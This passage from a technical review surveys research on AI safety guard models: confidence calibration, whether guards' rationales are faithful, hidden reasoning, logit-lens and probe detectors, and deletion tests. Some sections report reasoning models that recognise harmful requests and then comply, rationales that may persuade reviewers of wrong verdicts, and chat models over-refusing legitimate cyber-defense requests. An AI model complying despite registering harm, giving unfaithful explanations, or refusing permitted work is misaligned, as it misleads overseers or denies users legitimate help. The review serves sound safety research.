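Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning usually improved accuracy, by up to 11.1% in their fine-tuned models, which included hallucination detectors. Part of this gain may come from training, because a model that has learned to reason first may do poorly when it has to answer immediately. Fine-tuning their safety model on examples with reasoning raised its accuracy by 2.9% when it reasoned and lowered it by 3.1% when it didn't.

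Reasoning might help most with difficult prompts. GuardReasoner-VL beat ResponseGuard on harmful prompts, and Na suggests that reasoning is most useful when the user's intent is ambiguous. But most of the gap was on images, and Na suspects that both guards are limited by how well they perceive images. Just before the verdict, only about 6% of GuardReasoner-VL's attention was on the image, compared with 47% if attention were spread evenly over the input.

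### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model's probabilities before and after reasoning can both be accurate even when they differ. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) treats them as separate quantities. Confidence before reasoning should be the chance that the model will answer the question correctly, and confidence after reasoning should be the chance that the particular answer it has given is correct.

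Suppose the text in the example with 20 chains is unsafe. Before the guard reasons, it has a 75% chance of reaching the correct verdict, so its confidence should be 0.75. After it reasons, the ideal confidence is 1 if the chain led to "unsafe" and 0 if it led to "safe". CALIBER trains with these targets by comparing the confidence before reasoning with the share of correct answers in several attempts at the same question, and the confidence after reasoning with whether the current answer is correct.

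Finlay and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and general questions, not safety, and their models output both confidences as numbers in the text. On mathematics problems, the final confidence of a 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 2.8%, compared with 5.9% for the best method that used only one confidence. Swapping the two targets barely changed the ECE on these problems (2.4%), but raised it from 8.2% to 12.8% on trivia questions, which were not in the training data. Matching each confidence to its own target therefore seems to matter most on unfamiliar questions.

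A guard could use the same approach. The first number would show how hard a text is to judge, and the second how reliable the verdict is. If the second were much lower than the first, the guard could send the text to a human reviewer. But the changes in CALIBER were small. On the general questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points when its answer was correct and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

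In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) measured the probabilities reasoning models gave to the answer options at a point within or after their reasoning. In four of seven comparisons, these probabilities were worse than the model's stated confidence at separating correct answers from wrong ones. In models that don't reason, token probabilities had generally been better than stated confidence. Kumaran's explanation is that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread across the whole chain of reasoning, so a measurement at one point captures only part of it.

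Stated confidence has a different weakness. Kumaran later asked each model whether to give its answer to a user or withhold it. In 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and benchmark, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. These tests did not involve safety either, but a guard's stated confidence could likewise reflect how firmly it will keep to a verdict more than how likely the verdict is to be correct.

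### Does the rationale agree with the policy and the verdict?

A written chain, or rationale, looks like the missing reason for a verdict. At a minimum, it should apply the policy correctly and lead to the verdict that follows it. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, measure these two requirements separately:

1. Policy grounding: does the rationale identify the relevant rule and apply it correctly to the text?
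2. Decision entailment: does the verdict follow from the rationale?

A language model gives two scores from 1 to 10, and their weighted average measures overall consistency. The decision score should be 1 to 3 if the rationale describes a serious danger but the verdict is "safe". Wang and colleagues call this under-enforcement. In over-enforcement, the rationale describes no problem but the verdict is "unsafe". Ordinary fine-tuning on written rationales produced both kinds of error.

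To reduce these errors, they gave a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, the policy, a text and its correct label, and had it write a rationale. They trained ConsisGuard only on the rationales with high consistency scores. They also identified two groups of attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text), one involved in writing the rationale and the other in choosing the verdict. Further training kept the activity of both groups close to the pattern seen in consistent examples.

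The 7-billion-parameter version scored 9.39 for consistency on prompts, compared with 8.02 for the original model. Its average F1 on prompts was 81.6%, slightly above GuardReasoner 8B's 80.8%. F1 was lower on texts with lower consistency scores, so a low score can be a useful warning that the verdict may be wrong.

But more consistent rationales don't always mean more accurate verdicts. In another comparison, a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse outputs scored 9.65 for consistency on prompts, above ConsisGuard's 9.36, but had a lower F1 (80.7%). Wang and colleagues caution that the consistency scores may reflect the biases of the model that assigns them.

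A guard with a perfect consistency score can still give unfaithful rationales. The guard in the earlier example, which flags every text containing the word "bomb", could write that a bomb recipe breaks the rule on dangerous weapons. This rationale passes both tests because it applies the right rule and the verdict follows from it, but it doesn't mention that the word alone triggered the verdict. The training data may encourage such rationales, since DeepSeek-R1 was given the correct label before it wrote each one.

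### Hidden reasoning with an explanation on demand

Some newer guards reason in hidden activations and write an explanation only when asked. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from GuardReasoner and gradually replaces its written reasoning with hidden steps. At each step, the model uses its last hidden state as the next input, without turning it into a word. It stops when the probability of an end-of-reasoning token is high enough. On average, this takes two or three steps instead of about 270 tokens, and the 8-billion-parameter version needs 57 milliseconds per input instead of 792.

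Liu and colleagues also trained the original GuardReasoner models further, either with labels only or with written rationales. The table shows the average F1 for harmful requests, refusals and harmful responses.

| Size | Labels only | Written rationales | Hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 81.5% | 82.0% | 82.7% |
| 3B | 83.0% | 82.8% | 84.4% |
| 8B | 83.0% | 83.6% | 85.0% |

Written rationales made little difference, which agrees with Na's result for Llama 3.2 1B. Hidden reasoning did better at all three model sizes. All the versions started from models already trained on rationales, so the results don't show how a guard not trained on them would perform. Harder prompts also seem to benefit from more hidden steps. One step was enough for SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly harmful prompts, while performance on the harder prompts in HarmBench improved with up to four.

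A separate model with one billion parameters writes REALGUARD's explanations from the text and the guard's hidden states. For the largest guard, another language model, Qwen3.5-27B, judged 87.7% of these explanations acceptable. The figure was 83.8% when the explanation model received only the text, and 59.0% when it received only the hidden states. Because the model can usually write an acceptable explanation without the hidden states, an acceptable explanation is weak evidence of what happened inside the guard.

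Human reviewers agreed with Qwen3.5-27B on whether explanations were acceptable for 94.8% of 386 explanations. However, Qwen3.5-27B had also shortened the rationales used to train the explanation model, so it may favour explanations in that style. Liu and colleagues state that the usefulness of the explanations "does not establish causal faithfulness", and give an example of a fluent explanation that supports a wrong verdict.

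LR-GUARD's hidden reasoning is more structured. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) starts with a teacher model that writes the strongest argument that a prompt is safe, then the strongest argument that it is unsafe, then a comparison of the two. LR-GUARD replaces these passages with 32 special tokens, 8 for each argument and 16 for the comparison. It processes them in a single pass, then writes its verdict. On request, a second set of trained weights reconstructs the teacher's three passages from the stored activations.

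LR-GUARD was about 19 times as fast as its teacher and had a higher F1 on two of the three test sets that matched its training data. Its reconstructions were also close to the teacher's text, with an average semantic similarity of 0.83 to 0.89, where 1 is the maximum. This score measures how well LR-GUARD reproduces another model's reasoning. The reconstruction can also draw on the original prompt, so some of the similarity might come from there, as in REALGUARD.

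Islam and colleagues also tested whether the hidden reasoning affects the verdict. They replaced the activations at the 32 positions with those from another text of similar length. The probability of the correct label rose on average when the other text had the same correct label, and generally fell when it had the opposite one. This is causal evidence, which resampling and probes can't provide, that the hidden states influence the verdict.

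It doesn't show that the reconstructed passages describe that influence correctly. Replacing all 32 activations transfers everything they contain about the other text, and even a bare "harmful" signal would have the same effect. Testing a specific reason would require a narrower change, such as deleting the phrase the explanation cites. Islam and colleagues note that written reasoning does "not necessarily reflect the actual decision-making process".

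### Why use rationales anyway?

A guard that reasons before its verdict can check several conditions in turn. For example, a policy might ban advice on drug doses except when a verified clinician asks about a licensed drug. The guard must then determine whether the text contains dosing advice, who is asking and which drug it concerns. Na expects reasoning to help with such policies. Standard benchmarks seldom include them because they mostly test whether a guard can identify harmful text.

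Rationales may also make a policy easier to change, because an operator can see which rule the guard applied and reword it. ConsisGuard's tests don't measure this benefit, since they use a single policy with 25 risk categories. Operators can also change the policy of some guards that write no reasoning, such as Shieldstral. If a new policy requires retraining, a reasoning guard needs new rationales as well as new labels.

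A human reviewer can check the claims in a rationale. If one claim is that the message contains a request for a lethal dose, the reviewer can look for that request and overrule the guard if it isn't there. This can expose a wrong verdict even when the rationale isn't faithful. In the human evaluation of REALGUARD, people judged whether explanations were acceptable, but the evaluation didn't test whether the explanations helped reviewers catch more errors. That matters because a fluent, convincing rationale could also persuade a reviewer to accept a wrong verdict.

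Na suggests that operators run a fast guard on every text and generate explanations only for audits. REALGUARD's largest version takes about a quarter of a second to write an explanation.

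## What can be read before the final layer?

A model with 32 layers produces 31 intermediate hidden states at every token before the final one, which determines the next-token distribution. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can record these intermediate states. Some methods convert them into token probabilities, while others train a probe on them directly.

### The logit lens

Each layer of a transformer adds an update to the hidden state it receives. The state after any layer therefore has as many entries as the final one and can go through the same last step. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, works as follows:

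1. Run the model on a text and record the hidden state at one layer and one token.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation, which rescales the entries to a standard size.
3. Multiply the result by the output matrix W to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Apply softmax and read the distribution.

Using the lens is equivalent to assuming that later layers add nothing. In the toy classifier, the final state is (2, 1) and "unsafe" has a probability of 0.86. Suppose the state at a middle layer is (0, 1), and later layers add (2, 0). Without normalisation, the lens gives "The" a logit of 2 and the other three tokens a logit of 1 each. "The" then has a probability of 0.48, and "unsafe" and "safe" have 0.17 each.

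### The tuned lens

The assumption that later layers add nothing is often poor. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) measured how far the logit lens's average distribution was from the model's own. For GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, the gap was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, a small and a large model from another family differed by only 0.0068 bits. In two other models, the lens's top token at more than half the layers was often the last token the model had read.

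The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer before the logit lens:

tuned lens(*h*) = logit lens(A*h* + b)

The vector b approximates what later layers add on average, and the matrix A allows for layers that represent the same information in different directions. Belrose and colleagues fit both, without changing the model, so that the result matches the model's final distribution as closely as possible. If later layers in the toy case add (1, 0) on average, the corrected middle state is (1, 1), and "unsafe" rises to 0.61.

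A correction trained on one model also works on fine-tuned versions of that model, which matters for guards because most are fine-tuned from general models. On conversations, a lens trained on LLaMA 13B predicted the outputs of Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, about as well as a lens trained on Vicuna.

### Is a token at a middle layer a step in the computation?

Suppose the lens shows "bomb" at layer 15 while a guard processes a film review, and the guard then outputs "unsafe". This is not enough to conclude that the state at layer 15 represents a bomb, or that the guard flagged the review for that reason. The lens may only be repeating a word from the input, or it may decode the state differently from the way later layers use it. Even if the state does represent a bomb, later layers may not use that information.

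If texts about bombs usually end in the verdict "unsafe", the tuned lens's correction can also learn to turn a bomb-related state into "unsafe" before the guard has computed any verdict. Training the correction on the model's outputs instead of on correct answers limits how much it learns beyond what the model has learned, but doesn't prevent this problem.

Only an intervention can show whether the model uses what the lens displays. Belrose and colleagues identified the directions in the hidden state that most affected the tuned lens's predictions, then removed them from the model's hidden state. Removing these directions also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output. This supports the lens in general, but an auditor who reads "bomb" at layer 15 would still need to test whether the model uses it.

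### Entropy across the tokens of a prompt

A detector can use the logit lens without interpreting individual tokens. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) compute the entropy of the lens's probability distribution at each token of a prompt, then measure whether entropy rises or falls as the prompt goes on.

Suppose the entropies at four tokens are 5, 4, 3 and 3.5. Entropy falls in two of the three steps, so the downward "monotonicity" is 0.67. Kendall's tau instead compares all six pairs of tokens. Entropy falls in five and rises in one, so tau is (1 − 5) ÷ 6 = −0.67. For harmful prompts, entropy tended to fall in Llama and Qwen but rise in Gemma, so the method needs some labelled examples to set the direction for each model.

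The table shows the AUROC for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. The middle layer is about 69% of the way through each model. The last column uses harmless prompts from JailbreakBench that resemble harmful requests, instead of the usual harmless prompts.

| Model | Monotonicity, middle layer | Kendall's tau, middle layer | Kendall's tau, final layer | Monotonicity, look-alike prompts |
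|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.941 | 0.798 | 0.718 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.941 | 0.752 | 0.743 | 0.347 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.759 | 0.796 | 0.458 | 0.436 |

The average entropy of a prompt was a less consistent signal. In one comparison, its AUROC ranged from 0.617 for Gemma to 0.889 for Qwen. The advantage of middle layers also depends on the model. It is large for Gemma, but Qwen's monotonicity score was 0.929 at the final layer, almost as high as in its middle layers.

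With look-alike prompts, the AUROC falls below chance. On Llama, the method scored the harmless prompt as more harmful than the harmful one in about 65% of pairs. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is built more than whether it is harmful. Prompt length could explain part of the signal, since they did not compare their method with a detector that uses length alone. They also did not check whether the harmful prompts got past any model's refusals, so the results concern harmful requests in general, not successful jailbreaks.

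### Reasoning models that register harm and then comply

Some reasoning models seem to recognise a harmful request for most of their reasoning and then answer it anyway. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found this using a linear probe on last-layer hidden states rather than token probabilities. They trained the probe on 256 examples to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from normal answers to harmless ones, which it did with over 95% accuracy. They applied it to every token of the reasoning and called its output the refusal score.

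In models that often complied with harmful requests, such as two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, the score rose and stayed about as high as in safer models. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, the fixed text that closes the reasoning. Safer models, including Phi-4-Reasoning and the thinking version of Qwen3, showed little or no drop. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common.

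Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads that lowered the score. Switching off about 3% of the heads reduced the rate of harmful responses to below 10%. They also used the size of the drop to choose training examples:

| Training examples | Harmful responses, R1 Llama 8B | Harmful responses, R1 Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% |
| 700 with the largest drops | 5.0% | 3.0% |
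| All 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% |

These rates are for JailbreakBench. The intervention on the attention heads is good evidence that something at the end of the reasoning suppresses refusals. The evidence that the models "intended" to refuse before that is weaker. In the probe's training data, all the refusals were about harmful topics and all the normal answers were about harmless ones, so a high score may only mean that the reasoning is about something harmful, which would also be true if the model were planning how to comply.

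The result is compatible with the finding by Ri and colleagues that, after the first fifth of the reasoning, responses mostly agree on whether to refuse. They measured agreement among eight responses sampled from the same point, and all eight could refuse at one point and comply at a later one.

### Harm scores that rise through the layers

Other methods follow a score through the layers at a single token. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) fit, at each layer, the direction that best separates harmful prompts from safe ones. The harm score at a layer is the cosine similarity between that direction and the hidden state of the prompt's last token. This method again uses trained directions and doesn't use token probabilities.

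In Llama 3.1 8B, scores for harmful prompts were close to zero in roughly the first eight layers, then rose steadily to 0.4 or more. Scores for harmless prompts stayed near zero. The detector, HERALD, summarises the curve of each prompt's scores across the layers in seven numbers, such as the final value and the layer where the score first becomes high, and passes them to a tiny classifier. The table shows HERALD's average F1 on eight benchmarks with the full curve and with less information.

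| Information used | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 77.2% | 76.9% | 79.9% |
| Final layer only | 84.7% | 84.4% | 87.8% |
| Best single layer | 85.5% | 85.0% | 88.5% |
| Full curve | 86.3% | 86.3% | 89.3% |

The curve adds only 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points over the final layer alone, and random directions get within about 9 points of the full method. With OLMo2, HERALD had a higher average than all four guard models, the best of which scored 87.8%. With the other three language models, including Qwen3 8B, it scored lower than the best guard. Mohammad and Bayazıt's results therefore contradict their claim that HERALD detects jailbreaks better than every guard on all four language models.

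They also report that the score rises early for jailbreaks, around layer 7, and late for social stereotypes, around layer 19. This difference might help distinguish kinds of harm. However, the method fits a new direction at each layer, so the score may rise partly because harmful and safe prompts are easier to separate in later layers. A rising curve therefore doesn't prove that the model gradually identifies a prompt as harmful.

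Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, tested whether the rise itself matters. At each layer of nine models, they measured which side of a boundary between safe and unsafe a prompt was on, and how far it was from that boundary. Features that describe this position had an AUROC of 0.954, and features that describe only the change between layers had 0.900. Adding the change features and a third group, which describes the shape of the curve, to the position features raised the AUROC only to 0.955. Performance depended almost entirely on whether a prompt stayed on the unsafe side and how far it was from the boundary.

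Using several layers still helped, especially when few false alarms were allowed. At a false-positive rate of 3%, the combined method caught 64.3% of unsafe prompts, compared with 56.4% for a probe on the best single layer.

### Why probes fail on new data

Probes often do well on data that resembles their training data and badly on other data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last-layer states of seven chat models, using one collection of harmful prompts and one of ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections, but detected between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts from two other collections. Probes on the first or middle layer did no better overall.

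Three further tests suggest that the probes had learned the form of the prompts:

- A simple word-count classifier was 84% to 100% accurate on the original collections.
- When a language model replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into a question about bread, the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the now harmless prompts. After a rewording that changed the structure, they flagged at most 17%.
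- On harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, they raised false alarms 40% to 80% of the time.

Wang and colleagues then asked three of the models directly whether the same kinds of prompts were harmful. The models correctly classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the harmful prompts and at least 99.8% of the harmless ones. The models could therefore distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the probes had not detected that distinction.

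The log-odds of a verdict are themselves a linear probe on the final hidden state, but two differences from a fitted probe may explain this contrast. The question makes the model compute a judgment, which it may not do when it only reads a prompt. The direction of the log-odds probe also comes from the model's own training rather than from a few hundred examples.

The test's harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, which made it easy in one respect. On Hu's harder benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged most of the harmless texts when asked directly. The probes could still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, so their failure may also be partly due to thresholds.

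Sim and Park measured ranking on new data by training on six benchmarks and testing on a seventh. The best single-layer probe had an average AUROC of 0.842, well above chance but below the 0.941 it reached on familiar benchmarks. On the three hardest benchmarks, a cruder method that compares distances to the average safe and average unsafe prompt scored 0.837, compared with 0.825 for an optimised boundary. The optimised boundary separated the training prompts more sharply but kept only 31% of that separation on the new ones, while the cruder method kept about 95% of its own.

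### Guards built on sparse features

A probe outputs a single number with no explanation. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then reconstructs the state from them. Almost all the features are zero for any given token, so each one tends to respond to a narrower range of texts than a single entry of the hidden state. People name the features by looking at the texts that activate them.

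Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, apply this to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard:

1. Record each feature's highest activation in a set of complete safe and unsafe texts.
2. Score each feature by the difference between its unsafe and safe averages, divided by the sum of the two standard deviations.
3. Keep the features with the highest scores, typically 32.
4. At each new token, multiply the activations of these features by their scores and add them up.
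5. Stop the response if the sum exceeds a threshold.

The table compares the F1 of this method with that of the guard's ordinary written verdict.

| Test set | Written verdict | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis, prompts | 75.0% | 88.9% |
| Aegis 2.0, prompts | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| SimpleSafetyTests, prompts | 96.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF, responses | 63.2% | 88.8% |
| BeaverTails, responses | 84.8% | 81.2% |
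| Aegis 2.0, responses | 85.1% | 82.9% |

The features do better than the written verdict on all three sets of prompts. On responses, their higher average depends entirely on SafeRLHF. Part of the gain may come from selecting features on examples from public safety benchmarks, because the written verdict got no such adjustment. Moving from layer 9 to layer 18 raised F1 by roughly 20 points, and layer 27 did about as well.

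Some features worked as detectors for a single category, such as violence or privacy. Aswal and Hudelot (2025), in *LLMSymGuard*, had less success finding such features. They trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B. Only 473 features were active often enough to study, and 339 of those responded to things like punctuation or stock phrases. One responded to "here" in the opening shared by all the prompts. The remaining 134 responded to meaningful content, such as crime and evading the police, but each was active for several categories of harm.

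Their guard uses human-readable rules. The best rule blocks a prompt if at least eight meaningful features are highly active on the same token. It caught 78.8% of harmful prompts with a false-positive rate of 21.6%, while Llama Guard 3 1B caught 39.2% with no false positives. The autoencoder learned from only 1,500 prompts and from the first layer, where features are usually simple, so a larger one might separate the categories better.

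### How do the three approaches compare?

The accuracy figures in the table come from different tests, so they show what each approach has achieved and don't rank the approaches.

| | Output probabilities | Linear probe | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Label tokens' log-probabilities | Hidden states, labelled examples | Hidden states, an autoencoder for the layer, labelled examples |
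| Use with another model | Same labels, new threshold | New probe | New autoencoder, unless the models are closely related |
| What a person can read | Words | One score | Features with approximate names |
| Accuracy | 96.5% or more on easy prompts | Over 98% on familiar data, 0–43% on new harmful prompts | F1 of 79–91% on average |

The main advantage of output probabilities over hidden states is access, since providers of closed models don't usually give customers hidden states. Output probabilities also transfer more easily between models, because "unsafe" means the same in any model's vocabulary, while a direction in one model's hidden states has no meaning in another's. ProbGuard relies on this shared vocabulary when it converts tokens to text.

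Closely related models are an exception. A tuned lens trained on LLaMA also worked on Vicuna, and Fang and colleagues similarly propose reusing public autoencoders trained on the general model a guard was built from.

Probes need the fewest extra computing resources if the model is already processing the text. HERALD stores 262 kilobytes of directions for a 32-layer model, while a separate guard with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes.

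### What can the final distribution omit?

In principle, the final hidden state identifies the whole prompt, so later layers rarely erase information completely. But they can reduce it to differences too small to measure, or mix it up so that a simple classifier can't find it. For harmfulness, the loss is usually small. In Sim and Park's tests on familiar benchmarks, a probe on the final layer had an average AUROC of 0.933, compared with 0.941 for the best single layer.

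The distribution at one token can also lack information because it only has to predict the next token, and the model can retrieve other information from earlier positions when it needs it. A guard about to write "unsafe" doesn't need to choose between the codes for fraud and weapons until it writes the code, so the distribution at the verdict may contain little readable evidence of the kind of harm.

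The late drop in refusal scores is a similar case. An operator who reads the probabilities only at the start of the answer would see that the model is likely to comply, but would miss the high refusal scores during its reasoning. Those scores could still justify sending the answer to a reviewer, even though the model did not refuse.

Probes and other methods that read activations can also miss a safety feature. Swain and Dutta (2026) point out in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* that these methods can't detect the feature when other features keep it inactive.

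## Do the probabilities show why a text was judged unsafe?

A single probability can't show why a guard flagged a text, because guards that respond to different features of the text can output the same number. Comparing the probabilities for several versions of the text shows which parts raise the score.

### Two guards with the same score

Suppose guard A gives a high score to any text that contains the word "kill", and guard B gives a high score to any text whose writer wants to hurt someone.

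| Text | Guard A (word) | Guard B (intent) |
|---|---|---|
| I'm going to kill you | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| How do I kill a Python process? | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| You won't live to see Monday | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The second text asks how to stop a running program. No one can tell from the first row alone which guard produced the score. The rest of the next-token distribution doesn't show this either, because it can reflect every word in the text, including words that had no effect on the verdict.

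Testing more texts rules out more explanations, but more than one always remains. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) point out in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* that a model can match the rule "contains the word 'lizard'" on every text tested and still use another rule, such as "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word that no test is likely to include.

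Two guards may work differently even if they agree on every possible text. For example, one program can check whether a number is even by dividing it by two, and another by looking at the last digit. But tests of explanations often assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on how language models explain their own answers, says this assumption is also hard to apply when a model can give different answers to the same input.

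### Deleting a phrase

An auditor can choose which texts the guard reads, which makes causal tests possible. In a deletion test, the auditor removes one phrase, leaves everything else unchanged and compares the log-odds before and after. Suppose the score is 0.9 for the full text and 0.3 without the phrase:

log-odds with the phrase = log(0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 2.20

log-odds without it = log(0.3 ÷ 0.7) = −0.85

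Removing the phrase lowers the log-odds of "unsafe" by about 3.0, which makes the odds 21 times lower. Nothing else in the input changed, so the phrase caused the difference, apart from any small numerical noise.

Log-odds also show effects that are barely visible in the probabilities. A fall from 0.999 to 0.980 is again a change of about 3.0 in log-odds, although the probability drops by only 0.019 and the verdict stays the same.

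A deletion test shows that a phrase matters, but not which of its properties matters. In the example, deleting "kill" from "I'm going to kill you" lowers both guards' scores because it removes both the word and the threat. Replacing words can show which of the two each guard responds to. Only guard A's score falls when "murder" replaces "kill", which keeps the threat, and only guard B's falls when "a Python process" replaces "you", which removes the threat but keeps the word "kill".

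Adding a word to a text can also test what influences a model's answer. In an example from *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a model answers a question about Jordan, who stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and explains that this seems generous. If the answer changes when the text says Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the added word influenced it. The method uses such changes to assess whether the model's explanations include what influenced its answers.

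### When phrases depend on each other

Deleting one phrase at a time can mislead. The table gives the log-odds of "unsafe" for two imaginary texts, each with two suspicious phrases.

| Version | Either phrase is enough | Both phrases are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Without the first phrase | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Without the second phrase | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Without both | −0.8 | −0.8 |

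In the first text, deleting either phrase alone lowers the log-odds by only 0.2, so neither seems important, but deleting both lowers them by 3.0. In the second text, deleting either phrase alone lowers the log-odds by 3.0, and so does deleting both, so adding the two separate effects would give 6.0, twice the actual drop.

SHAP, a widely used explanation method, avoids this double counting by averaging a phrase's effect over all the orders in which the phrases could be deleted. In the first text, the first phrase has an effect of 0.2 if it is deleted first and 2.8 if it is deleted second. In the second text, the effects are 3.0 and 0. Both pairs average 1.5. The averages correctly add up to the effect of deleting both phrases, but they can't distinguish the two texts. An auditor who needs to know whether one phrase was enough has to look at the effect of deleting each phrase separately.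 With 20 phrases, SHAP has to approximate the average because it would otherwise need to test more than a million combinations.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) also object to tests that change only one concept at a time, because such tests can miss how a model combines several concepts.

### When the edited text is unnatural

Deleting "kill" from the Python question leaves "How do I a Python process?" Few sentences like this appear in a guard's training data, so its score may change because of the broken grammar. Deleting other phrases of similar length provides a control. If random deletions change the log-odds by 0.5 on average and deleting the suspicious phrase changes them by 3.0, broken grammar explains little of the effect.

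Mayne and colleagues found that applying an earlier editing method to breast cancer data produced patients whose medical details contradicted each other. They instead compared real records that differed in at most two features. XSTest provides something similar for guards, with natural questions that use alarming words in harmless ways.

### Why "unsafe" and not "safe"?

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) introduced contrastive attribution for language models, which explains why a model predicted one token instead of another. Their example is GPT-2's prediction of "barking" after "Can you stop the dog from". Ordinary methods usually attribute most of the prediction to the last word, "from", which only explains why a verb ending in "-ing" comes next. With contrastive attribution, "dog" explains why the model preferred "barking" to "crying",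 and "stop" explains why it preferred "barking" to "walking".

For a guard, the contrastive effect of a phrase is

(fall in the logit of "unsafe" when the phrase is deleted) − (fall in the logit of "safe")

Suppose deleting a phrase lowers the logit of "unsafe" from 5 to 3 and the logit of "safe" from 3 to 1. The phrase has an effect of 2 on the "unsafe" logit, but its contrastive effect is 0 because it raises both logits equally. The contrastive effect is the same as the change in log-odds, so the deletion test above already explains why the guard preferred "unsafe" to "safe".

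When a classifier has more than two labels, the explanation depends on which two are compared. In Qwen3Guard, the phrase that moves a text from "safe" to "controversial" may differ from the one that moves it from "controversial" to "unsafe".

Yin and Neubig tested the method on sentences in which grammar determines the relevant word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" is the reason to write "themselves" and not "herself". Contrastive explanations identified the relevant words better than ordinary explanations, which did not always beat random scores. This is a fair test only if the models used the grammatically relevant word, which is plausible but not certain.

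### A blank input and the word "unsafe"

Near-empty inputs are an extreme version of these tests. Liu and colleagues gave six guards a prompt containing only a space, then one containing only the word "unsafe". The table shows their results, converted to probabilities of "unsafe".

| Guard | Blank prompt | The word "unsafe" | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 24.5% | 81.8% | 2.6 |
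| Llama Guard 2 | 1.1% | 16.5% | 2.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5% | 46.9% | 2.1 |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 70.6% | 90.5% | 1.4 |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 46.9% | 83.5% | 1.7 |
| WildGuard | 0.5% | 8.0% | 2.9 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the word changes the verdict of only two guards, the original Llama Guard and the permissive Aegis Guard. The defensive Aegis Guard already flags the blank prompt. WildGuard's log-odds change about as much as Llama Guard 2's and more than those of the other four, but its score for a blank prompt is so low that the effect seems small and it still answers "safe".

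This result shows that a single word, sent without a request, can change a guard's log-odds by 2 or 3. It is weaker evidence that guards rely on keywords in ordinary messages. "Unsafe" is also a label in some guards' templates, so including it in the prompt may make the guard more likely to repeat it. Testing words such as "kill", "safe" and "banana" would help distinguish between these explanations.

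Liu and colleagues also paired a blank response with 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts and had three versions of Llama Guard classify the response. A blank response is harmless whatever the prompt, but Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones. The two earlier versions showed similar gaps, so all three models' classifications of the response depended largely on the prompt.

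### Newer evidence of shortcuts

*GLiGuard* (2026) reviews safe prompts that its guard flagged and finds that several contain words or phrases such as "charge", "punish" or "burn it down", used harmlessly or figuratively. The review covers only selected errors, so it doesn't show how often such wording causes false alarms. It also doesn't include tests that delete the wording to confirm that it caused the flags.

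A guard can also rely on a topic instead of particular words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) studied chat models that refuse legitimate requests from people who defend computer systems. A classifier using embeddings of the prompts predicted refusals with an AUC of 0.827, while one using keywords had an AUC of 0.572, close to chance. Refused prompts also tended to be similar to one another. Among the ten nearest neighbours of a refused prompt, 32.7% were also refused, compared with 12.3% of all prompts.

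The paper concludes that the models respond to similarity in meaning rather than follow simple keyword rules. For example, defenders and attackers may both ask how a piece of malware stays on a computer. But embeddings contain information about many properties of a prompt, so their success in predicting refusals doesn't show which property caused them. Keywords may have predicted little because most requests from defenders contain alarming words, whether or not the model refuses. These results concern refusals by chat models, and guards may behave differently.

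### LEG and ARBITER: guards that point to words

Two guards from 2026 identify the words behind an "unsafe" verdict, and their developers tested these explanations by removing the words. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LEG, which has between 22 and 304 million parameters. One output layer classifies the prompt and another labels each word as safe or unsafe, both using the same internal representation of the text.

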